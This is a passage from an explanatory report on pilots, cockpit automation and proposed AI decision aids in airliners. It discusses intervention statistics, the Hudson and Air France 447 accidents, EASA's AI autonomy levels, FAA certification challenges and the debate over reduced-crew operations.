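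Flight data can fill some of the gap, but they are hard to interpret. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully complied with the published arrival procedure, meaning they stayed within 300 feet vertically and a mile to either side of it. Some of the other crews may have used good judgement, such as by avoiding storms, and some may have made careless mistakes, but the flight tracks alone are not enough to tell which.

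### How often crews intervene

The most widely quoted figure on ordinary flights comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). The group's specialists came from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, universities and the pilots' union ALPA. According to Claims Journal (2013), the group studied 26 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which automation played a role, along with incident reports, cockpit audits and anonymous accounts from pilots. It also interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations, according to the US business aviation association NBAA (2014).

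In a cockpit audit, a trained observer watches the crew on a normal flight and records the hazards they meet, the errors they make and how they recover. Holbrook and Null say the group's main figure, that pilots intervened to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, comes from such observations.

Auditors also saw pilots make mistakes. KUNC's *Air Safety on Autopilot* (2011) describes a study group, apparently the same one at an earlier stage, that found manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. Such errors were also a factor in most of the accidents the group studied. Some pilots did not know that the automation was disconnected, and others failed to monitor or maintain their speed.

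Holbrook later combined the 20 per cent with accident statistics. From 2007 to 2016 the world's jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of those accidents, the number of interventions for each accident involving human error is

(0.20 × 244,000,000) / (0.80 × 388) ≈ 157,000

Pilots' unions have made much of this result. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents it as a thought exercise and concludes that "pilots cause safety every day". BALPA's *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, from the British pilots' union, calls it the estimate of a NASA study and argues that the true rate is probably much higher, because the figure covers only malfunctions. The inputs are of very different kinds:

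| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Malfunctions managed on 20% of flights | Observed on a sample of audited flights |
| Manual flying errors on 25% of flights | Observed on a sample of audited flights |
| 388 accidents in 244 million departures | Counted worldwide |
| Human error in up to 80% of accidents | Judged by investigators after the event |
| 157,000 interventions per accident involving human error | Extrapolated from the first, third and fourth figures |

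The calculation treats the audited flights as typical of flights worldwide. More importantly, it doesn't show how many of the malfunctions would have led to an accident if the crew had done nothing. A malfunction can be anything from one failed screen out of six to an engine fire. The same arithmetic applied to manual flying errors would give 61 million flights with an error in ten years, nearly all of which landed safely. Concluding that pilots prevented 49 million accidents is as unreasonable as concluding from those errors that they nearly crashed 61 million times.

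The number is more useful as a target for automation. Even if pilotless airliners eliminated every accident involving human error and introduced no new kind of accident, they would still have a malfunction on one flight in five. To match the present safety record, they could let no more than about one malfunction in 157,000 lead to an accident. Nobody knows whether existing automation could do this, because crews have been there to handle the malfunctions.

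Holbrook and colleagues also interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport to learn what crews do when a flight departs from the plan. They asked each pilot to describe an unexpected event. The pilots reported predicting that a published arrival would not work, agreeing in advance on what would make them change plan, and delaying a decision until they had more information. They also reported warning other aircraft by radio after hitting a bird, which did not help their own flight. The interviewers did not ask how often such events happened, so the study describes pilots' methods without measuring their benefit.

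Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined 14 accidents in which crews had prevented the worst outcome. On United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, for example, an engine failure disabled every hydraulic system. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Sarter and colleagues concluded that pilots recognise when to depart from a checklist and can solve new problems by trial and error. Because the study selected accidents that crews had made less severe, it shows that pilots can do this but not how often they succeed.

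Crews can also turn a manageable failure into a disaster. In February 2015 one engine of a TransAsia Airways ATR 72 lost power after take-off from Taipei, and the captain shut down the other one. The aircraft crashed into a river, killing 43 people.

### Dependency and lost practice

The 2013 working group reported that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. A study for ICAO's licensing panel examined this problem using 77 accident reports and 309 reports of major incidents, and made 17 findings. A 2019 working paper that the United States and several other countries submitted to ICAO's assembly described automation dependency as a lack of confidence. Dependent pilots feel fully able to control the aircraft only when all its automation is working, partly because they lack practice in flying by hand.

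Dependency differs from automation bias, because a dependent pilot may suspect that the machine is wrong and still hesitate to take over. A captain who doubts the route to B may still press the button to concur because they are not confident of flying the aircraft without the system that proposed it.

The 386 reports in the panel's study can establish that such problems occur and suggest how they develop. But because every report describes a flight on which something went wrong, the reports cannot show how much dependency raises the risk of an accident. Researchers would also need to know how many equally dependent pilots completed their flights without trouble.

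Simulator tests measure the loss of skill more directly. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A captain needs these reasoning skills to judge a machine's proposal.

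In one test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Long experience therefore seems a poor substitute for practice. Gan and Gan (2026) review this study and others in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, and point out that none of them isolates the mechanism. Doing so would require following the same people as their practice changed.

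A closer measurement comes from medicine. After clinics introduced an AI system that helped doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures done without the system fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

Gan and Gan also modelled how much checking skill an organisation would choose to maintain. In their example, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the better of two automated checkers is working, against 86.8 per cent with the worse one. But with the better checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When that checker first fails, its people detect only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent with the worse checker. These figures are calculated, not drawn from real organisations, but they show how a good average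 record can hide how few errors people would catch if the checker failed.

Airlines face a similar incentive. At an event covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to fly by hand in any malfunction but normally makes them use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. US rules require an airline pilot to have made only three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

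*Smoothing Automation's Path* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that a European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) panel reviewed more than 100 issues between crews and automation and gave 12 of them top priority. These included the decline of manual and cognitive skills and the difficulty of regaining control after automation disconnects. The panel ranked the issues by judgement rather than measurement.

### US Airways flight 1549

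On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles. They had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft came down.

Airbus had designed its checklist for losing both engines for a failure above 20,000 feet, and Skiles had time for only about a third of it. Sullenberger had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail, without waiting to reach that step. This secured the electrical supply and kept the aircraft's flight envelope protection working. The controller offered runways at LaGuardia and Teterboro airports. Sullenberger judged that he could reach neither, so he landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

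The NTSB later had pilots attempt the return to an airport in a simulator. These pilots knew about the failure beforehand and turned towards a runway at once, and 8 of the 15 valid attempts succeeded. When one pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the situation, the aircraft did not reach the runway. The investigators concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival.

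The captain's response is good evidence of human adaptability. No procedure fitted the emergency, and he had to compare an uncertain glide over a crowded city with a landing on water, for which he had no practical training in the aircraft. He also took one step out of order because he could see that it mattered at that moment.

But the simulator results also suggest that a computer might have reached LaGuardia if it had detected the failure immediately and turned back without the 35-second delay. Almost half of the prompt attempts failed, so turning back would have endangered people on the ground as well as those on board. If the computer had first asked the pilots to agree, it could have lost the time it needed to return.

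The aircraft's automation also helped. Near the end of the glide the aircraft was slower than Sullenberger intended, and the envelope protection let him pull the stick fully back without stalling. The flight therefore shows what a crew and a partly automated aircraft can do together, but no computer proposed landing on the river for the crew to approve or reject.

### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 was an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest, and two co-pilots remained. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes and the airspeed readings became unreliable. The crash followed in less than four and a half minutes:

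1. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall.
2. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 and lost speed.
3. The stall warning sounded, but the crew did not identify the stall. The co-pilot mostly kept pulling back.
4. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling rapidly.
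5. The aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

According to the French investigators' final report in 2012, the original fault, incorrect airspeed displays, lasted about a minute at most. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, and holding a suitable pitch and thrust would probably have kept the aircraft safe until the readings were correct again. But neither co-pilot had any high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand.

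The equipment made the crew's task harder. When the measured speed was extremely low, the system rejected the data behind the stall warning and the warning stopped. It could start again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the danger back. At times the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, also indicated that the nose should go up. The investigators thought this might have reassured the co-pilot that he was doing the right thing. If so, he made a deadly version of the error people make in the laboratory when they follow bad advice.

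The investigators of flight 447 also studied more than a dozen earlier cases in which A330s and related A340s lost their airspeed readings, and the crews kept control in all of them. A list of accidents would record flight 447 as a failure by pilots but leave out these successes, which are the kind Holbrook and colleagues wanted to study. The earlier cases indicate that crews can survive a sudden return of control, but not that every crew is ready for it.

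The situations differed as much as the crews did, so it would be unfair to conclude simply that one crew was good and the other bad. Flight 1549 was at low altitude in daylight, its crew were already flying by hand, and the loss of thrust was unmistakable. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected in darkness and cloud, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with contradictory signals and the captain out of the cockpit.

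Requiring the co-pilots' concurrence would not have prepared them any better. They could have approved every change of route that night and still had no practice flying a large aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet. Keeping people in charge requires training and clear displays as well as a requirement that they approve automated decisions.

### The missing comparison

No airline operates passenger jets that make all their own decisions, so nobody can compare their accident rate with that of crewed aircraft. The existing rate measures how safely pilots and automation fly together. The share of accidents that pilots cause does not show whether flying would be safer without them, because they may also prevent many accidents, and a machine might do just as well in their place.

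Kramer describes the closest experiment, a joint NASA and FAA test in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Two-pilot crews, reduced crews and single pilots dealt with six kinds of abnormal event, including a hydraulic leak. Kramer acknowledges that little or no quantitative data exist on how many accidents crews avert. Werfelman (2018) quotes the researchers' conclusion that pilots' adaptability was "instrumental in overcoming non-normal conditions", even when one pilot flew alone. But every simulated flight had at least one pilot, so the experiment couldn't test what would happen without any.

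A real trial would take an enormous number of flights. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial passenger jet at about 2 in 10 million flights. If an aircraft has a fatal accident rate of *p* per flight, the chance that it completes *n* flights without one is about e^(−*np*), which drops to 5 per cent when *np* = 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pilotless airliner was no worse than today's, its operators would need

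*n* = 3 / 0.0000002 = 15 million

flights without a single fatal accident. At the average rate for 2007 to 2016, all the world's jets together took about seven months to make that many departures.

Removing pilots would not remove human error. Arbuckle and colleagues argued that it would leave the full burden of error with designers and manufacturers, as MCAS partly illustrates. In similar guidance, ICAO calls the argument for automating to reduce human error "often misguided", because the errors may move elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt that a pilotless airliner would be free of accidents caused by human error, but they do not prove it would have more accidents overall.

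The case for concurrence needs a different comparison, between crews who must approve a decision aid's proposals and equally capable crews who can only veto or override them. Flight 1549 does not show which arrangement is better, because the power to override would have been enough for Sullenberger to land on the river. The malfunctions on one flight in five do not show this either, because the auditors counted crews who responded to faults, not crews who judged a computer's plan.

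## What do regulators and pilots now ask of AI in the cockpit?

Regulators do not generally require a pilot's agreement before an AI system in the cockpit acts. EASA's guidance would let some systems make decisions themselves as long as a pilot can step in. The FAA has concentrated on how a manufacturer could prove such a system safe, and it leaves the pilot's role to existing rules on automation. Pilots' associations want the system to offer options and do nothing until a pilot chooses one. Nobody has measured whether crews do better choosing from options or vetoing the system's decisions, so all three positions rest partly on judgement.

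Most of the new guidance concerns machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to behave. An expert system of the 1980s might have contained a written rule that the runway must be longer than 2,500 metres. A diversion aid based on machine learning would instead adjust thousands of internal numbers until its rankings matched the good choices in a large set of past or simulated diversions.

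### EASA's levels of AI

EASA set out its scale in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The scale has six levels:

| Level | Name | What the system does | Who decides | Pilot's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | The pilot | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the pilot choose between options | The pilot | Full |
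| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions, and may make decisions that the pilot can check one by one | The pilot, or the system under the pilot's direction | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently | Both | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can overrule it for safety after an alert | The system | Limited |
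| 3B | Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | The system | None |

In EASA's scheme, authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. An aid that must wait for a "GO" therefore has no authority, however persuasive its advice.

The line between 1B and 2A depends on who carries out the decision. At 1B the pilot does. At 2A the system does, even if the pilot made the decision, and EASA's example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach. Concurrence therefore belongs at 2A, since the machine acts once the pilot has agreed. Three versions of the diversion aid would probably fall as follows:

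| Version of the aid | Level | If the captain does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B and C, and leaves the captain to enter a route | 1B | The aircraft keeps to its old route |
| Prepares the route to B and flies it after a "GO" | 2A | The aircraft keeps to its old route |
| Announces a turn towards B and makes it after 30 seconds | 2A or 2B | The aircraft turns towards B |

The second version might also qualify for 1B. EASA classifies only the system that contains machine learning, so a manufacturer could argue that the learned part only ranks airports and that an ordinary flight management system flies the aircraft. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

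The third version, the countdown, is harder to classify. EASA's examples of 2A include a system that decides, at the last moment of an approach, whether to land or climb away, while the pilot watches and can overrule it. That system does not wait for approval. The countdown could also count as 2A if the captain can check and stop the turn towards B in the same way. But if the aid makes such choices with some independence and the captain only supervises, it is 2B. An airline that bought a "level 2A" aid would still have to ask what the aircraft does if the pilot does not respond.

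The level also stays fixed for the life of the design. In the Cognitive Cockpit, a task could move between levels during a flight, but EASA classifies a system by its most independent function. If an aid waited for a "GO" from a conscious crew but diverted the aircraft by itself when they passed out, EASA would set its level by the second function. MCAS would have had no level, even though it acted without the pilots' approval, because it was a conventional program and not AI.

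### How much may depend on a learned system

EASA also limits how much harm a learned component could do. Aviation engineers grade hardware and software by the worst effect of a failure, from A for a catastrophe to E for no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept only components graded C or below if they learn from examples labelled with the right answers, and D or below if they look for patterns in unlabelled data. Designers may not give a learned component a lower grade than its function would otherwise need. EASA says it will revisit these limits as experience grows.

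Sending a crippled airliner to the wrong airport could destroy it, which points to grade A. A manufacturer might argue against that grade on the grounds that the captain approves every route, so a bad ranking would only add to the crew's work. That argument holds only if captains reject bad routes, and in Smith and McCoy's experiment, four of the ten pilots who received an automatic proposal accepted a poor one.

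EASA wants the system to detect some of its own limits. Engineers must define the conditions in which it should work and monitor whether incoming data fall outside them. The diversion aid could easily flag a runway longer than any in its training data. EASA warns that such monitoring is much harder for images and language than for simple tables of numbers. Monitoring would also miss volcanic ash if the aid received no data on it.

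The guidance also covers pilots' limits. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask whether the role a designer expects of the human is realistic in abnormal conditions. For the diversion aid, that would mean testing busy captains with good routes as well as bad ones.

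### What is binding and what is only proposed

None of these levels is yet a general legal requirement. This was the position in Europe in September 2026:

| Document | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU air operations rules | Binding | Require two pilots at the controls of large airliners |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Reaches aircraft through aviation rules |
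| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Covers levels 1 and 2 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 | Would add detailed specifications for trustworthy AI |
| Concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed on 3 June 2026 | Would extend the guidance to level 3 |

The AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk systems to aircraft indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA's first step in doing so was the 2025 notice, which it intended as a common framework that other areas of aviation could adopt later. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second notice was due in 2026 to write the framework into the rules for each area. EASA's September paper listed the first notice as still a proposal and did not mention the second.

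Guidance can still become legally binding in a particular case. When no existing standard fits a new design, EASA can attach special conditions to the design's certification, and the manufacturer must meet them. By the time EASA published its 2023 AI roadmap, it was already using special conditions to apply its early concept papers to certification projects.

Proposed Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, covers systems whose user may be remote or absent. It also covers symbolic AI, which includes expert systems. EASA had noticed that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards systems built on explicit knowledge. Engineers can read a written rule, but Martin warned in 1986 that they may not notice when one is missing.

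### Why a learned system is hard to certify

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, starts from the engineering problem behind that retreat. Conventional certification relies on tracing what a system does back to a reason for doing it. For an ordinary diversion program, the chain might run like this:

1. The aircraft must not divert to a runway on which it cannot stop.
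2. The program must therefore reject any runway shorter than the landing distance plus a margin.
3. A programmer writes a comparison that does this.
4. A tester tries runways just above and just below the limit, and links each result to the requirement.

Engineers can still write the first requirement for a learned aid and run the last test, but they cannot find the second and third steps inside the program. The FAA gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic. No single weight contains the runway rule. Runway length may affect hundreds of weights that weather and flying time also affect, and changing one weight to correct a ranking may alter other rankings.

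Engineers can confirm that the computer runs the network exactly as its developers specified, but this doesn't show that the network ranks airports sensibly. Brian Smith pointed out the same problem with expert systems at the 1985 panel. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify in advance how a network could go wrong.

The FAA's suggested remedies include extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the whole system and aircraft. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an aid makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent test cases without one. The result would apply only to flights like those in the test, so tests of diversions in clear air would not show how the aid handles volcanic ash.

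EASA suggests allowing for the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + generalisation gap

If the aid puts the wrong airport first in 1 per cent of its training cases, and engineers can show that its error rate on new cases is at most 2 percentage points higher, the safety assessment should use 3 per cent. That figure is an average, so the aid could be right on nearly every ordinary flight and still be wrong on most flights in some rare kind of weather. EASA acknowledges that it still lacks accepted methods for some of its objectives at the highest grades.

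The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A manufacturer can test each version of a learned aid before releasing it. A learning aid might rank the same options differently on Monday and Friday from the same data, and the FAA regards the assurance of such systems as a research topic. If the aid learned from captains' approvals, it would also learn from those given without checking.

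For now, the FAA wants industry to gain experience where failures do little harm, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones. It works out requirements with individual companies in project-specific papers. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the agency's roadmap does not predict how quickly aviation will adopt AI, whereas EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The final report on US research from 2021 to 2024, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI systems with confidence.

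The two regulators also describe the machine's place in the crew differently. EASA's example of level 2B is a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the pilot in ordinary language and shares out tasks as the flight goes on. The FAA says that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The agency is concerned that a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague will expect it to fail as a person does, and will be unsure who is responsible. The FAA holds that when automation takes over a job people used to do, responsibility moves to the system's designer.

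### What the pilots' associations want

Responsibility is central to the pilots' case too. In December 2025 the European Cockpit Association (ECA) joined the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) in a position paper that the aviation press took up the following month. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* calls for four things whenever AI supports a decision in flight:

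- The system presents options, "never a fixed outcome".
- The pilot can see how it selected them and how confident it is in each.
- The pilot chooses an option, or none, and starts any action.
- The pilot can override any automation that acts on the system's output.

A single button marked B would fail the first test, even though it requires the pilot's concurrence. A veto would fail the third. The associations are asking for something closer to McDaniel's level 5, where the pilot picks from a list. That would remove the extra work a captain at level 6 must do to go to C.

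They argue that people who answer for a decision must control it. If a captain and a machine share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may start to choose what is easiest to defend. A captain might follow the computer's advice even though he prefers another option, because refusing it would be awkward to explain to an inquiry. Requiring the captain's concurrence does not remove that pressure, and neither does giving him a list of options if the machine has ranked them.

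In its August 2025 paper, the European Cockpit Association also called the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. It warned that airlines may put efficiency and savings first, and that pilots must be independent enough to resist. Suppose an airline asked for a diversion aid that gave extra weight to airports where it had its own mechanics and hotel contracts. The aid might work as specified and still favour the company's interest over the passengers'. A captain's refusal would be useful even if the program contained no error. This is one of the better arguments for concurrence, though it assumes the captain can see what the ranking takes into account and does not feel the same pressure from the airline.

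ECA and IFALPA would also exclude "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, from safety-related uses. Taken literally, this would rule out many neural networks. EASA is more permissive. It accepts that engineers may not always be able to explain a system fully, and that they can then try to limit the remaining risk by other means. The disagreement is over whether testing and safeguards can substitute for understanding how a system works. Aviation accepts some equipment largely on its measured performance, but engineers can usually explain why that equipment works.

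The request for explanations and confidence figures is reasonable, but these may not improve the pilot's choice. In experiments by Endsley and Kiris, and by Bansal and colleagues, people did not judge advice any better when they saw such information. The associations themselves want pilots to challenge the system's output and to trust the system only as much as its record justifies. They criticise efforts to build trust in AI as a kind of branding. The FAA likewise avoids speaking of trust in AI in its roadmap, while EASA lists "enabling trust by end users" among its challenges.

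Airlines collect recordings of crews' actions for safety monitoring, and manufacturers could train a diversion aid on them. ECA and IFALPA want pilots to consent collectively to that use and to be compensated for it.

The associations say that a pilot should start every action, but also that AI should have the same authority as any normal aircraft system. These principles conflict because some normal systems act without a pilot's approval, such as the protection that stops an Airbus from stalling. If engineers used machine learning to improve that protection, the first principle would require a pilot to start its response when there was no time to do so, while the second would let it act on its own. The associations' paper makes most sense for decisions like a diversion, where the crew have minutes to choose.

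### The case for delegating more

Collision avoidance shows why a general demand that AI offer pilots options would be hard to apply. The FAA notes that machine learning helped to produce the risk models in ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Its designers optimised the logic on the ground, so it does not change in flight. The system instructs the crew to climb or descend, and offering a list of three manoeuvres instead would undo the coordination between the two aircraft.

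The US military has tried delegating the flying itself. In 2014, DARPA began the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) to develop a kit that could fly existing aircraft from take-off to landing with a smaller crew and handle some failures. Aurora Flight Sciences built a version with a robotic arm that worked the ordinary controls from the co-pilot's seat. Sikorsky connected its software to a helicopter's flight controls. The operator enters a mission on a tablet, and Sikorsky's system flies it and steers around obstacles. In some trials it also selected a landing zone.

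With Sikorsky's system, the operator approves the mission but not each turn, and a pilot on board can take back the controls. In February 2022, a Black Hawk with the system flew for half an hour at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board, so only people on the ground could intervene. The flight showed that the system could fly the helicopter in a planned demonstration, but it did not test how well the system would choose between three airports when none was clearly suitable.

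Airbus has tested a system closer to the diversion over the sea. Its DragonFly demonstrator, announced in January 2023, let an A350-1000 select an airport, divert to it and land automatically if the crew became incapacitated. As with Garmin's Autoland, the justification for acting without the crew's approval would not apply if the crew were healthy.

The general argument for delegating more to automation also applies outside emergencies. Pilots have limited attention, and every request for approval uses some of it. As machines improve, requiring a pilot's approval also becomes less likely to prevent more errors than it adds. Both points favour letting a well-tested system act alone on tasks with a clear goal, so that the pilot can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. The case for delegating the choice of airport is weaker, because when experts disagree about the right answer, it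 is hard to show that a system makes few errors.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a proposal from manufacturers to let one pilot fly during much of the cruise while the other sleeps. Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this, and that new equipment, procedures and training would make up for the missing pilot. Airlines now carry extra pilots on long routes so that two can be at the controls while others rest, and the proposal aims to reduce the number needed. IFALPA opposes the idea. Its *Two Pilots, One Priority* describes such plans as removing pilots from the flight deck in favour of reliance on technology. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since manufacturers hope to sell new equipment and pilots hope to keep their jobs.

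### Who checks the machine when one pilot is asleep?

EASA studied two versions of the proposal. In extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO, two pilots are on board but only one is at the controls for part of the cruise. In single-pilot operations, the cockpit has only one pilot from take-off to landing. EASA notes that EU rules now require two pilots at the controls of every turbojet airliner and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

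Crews already have short periods with only one pilot on duty. Under EASA's guidance on controlled rest, one pilot may sleep in the seat for up to 45 minutes and should then have 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The eMCO proposal would extend the solo period to between 120 and 150 minutes and make it routine. The solo period would start only with the automatic flight controls engaged, no significant failures, and no bad weather or other trouble expected.

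If the right engine fails over the sea while the captain is asleep, the co-pilot must control the aircraft, start the checklist, wake the captain and consider the aid's proposal to fly to B. Studies reviewed by Rutten and colleagues suggest that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. At 400 knots the aircraft would cover about 230 nautical miles in that time, half the distance to A. So the co-pilot will probably have to concur or refuse alone, although the captain remains the pilot in command.

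How much protection the crew lose depends on how independently two pilots check. If each would catch 60 per cent of the aid's bad proposals, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 per cent

But both pilots read the same screens and may share the same assumptions, so the real gain from a second pilot is likely to be smaller. In Skitka's experiment with students, a second crew member made no significant difference. This casts doubt on the 84 per cent, but it is a poor reason to remove a trained co-pilot, who also flies, talks to controllers and may notice that the captain is unwell.

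EASA's researchers tested eMCO with crews in simulators of the Airbus A320 and A350. According to EASA, the A350 trials took place in Munich in September 2024 and examined workload, awareness and decision-making. Rutten and colleagues report several results from the project's experiments:

- After an interrupted rest, crews found it difficult to start working as a team again. The sleeper had only just woken and had been out of touch with the flight for a long time.
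- Most participants in one experiment had trouble keeping to the recovery period. Several thought a fixed wait unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the resting pilot was the captain.
- The trials on sleep inertia did not detect any effect on the crew's performance after an interrupted rest.

The last result is mildly encouraging for the proposal, but the researchers still advised allowing for up to 35 minutes of sleep inertia because of the earlier studies. A set briefing procedure, which the crews lacked, might fix some of the teamwork problems, and a good briefing display might also help. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could estimate how much those systems would help.

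A second computer could check the first while one pilot slept. But if both computers used the same outdated weather report, they would make the same recommendation, and the awake pilot would have even less reason to question it.

In 2025 EASA concluded that, with present cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots. Its main concerns included cross-checks, fatigue, sleep inertia, physiological needs and the detection of an incapacitated pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the same conclusion for one-pilot crews. Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, and supporters of reduced crews have not met the standard of equal safety, though the finding does not prove that such crews are more dangerous.

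EASA has since turned to what it calls the "Smart Cockpit", which reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness. It wants airlines to use this equipment with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. The two-pilot rule still stands. The next full revision of the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which sets the agency's rulemaking priorities, is due towards the end of 2026 and, according to EASA, will apply from 2027.
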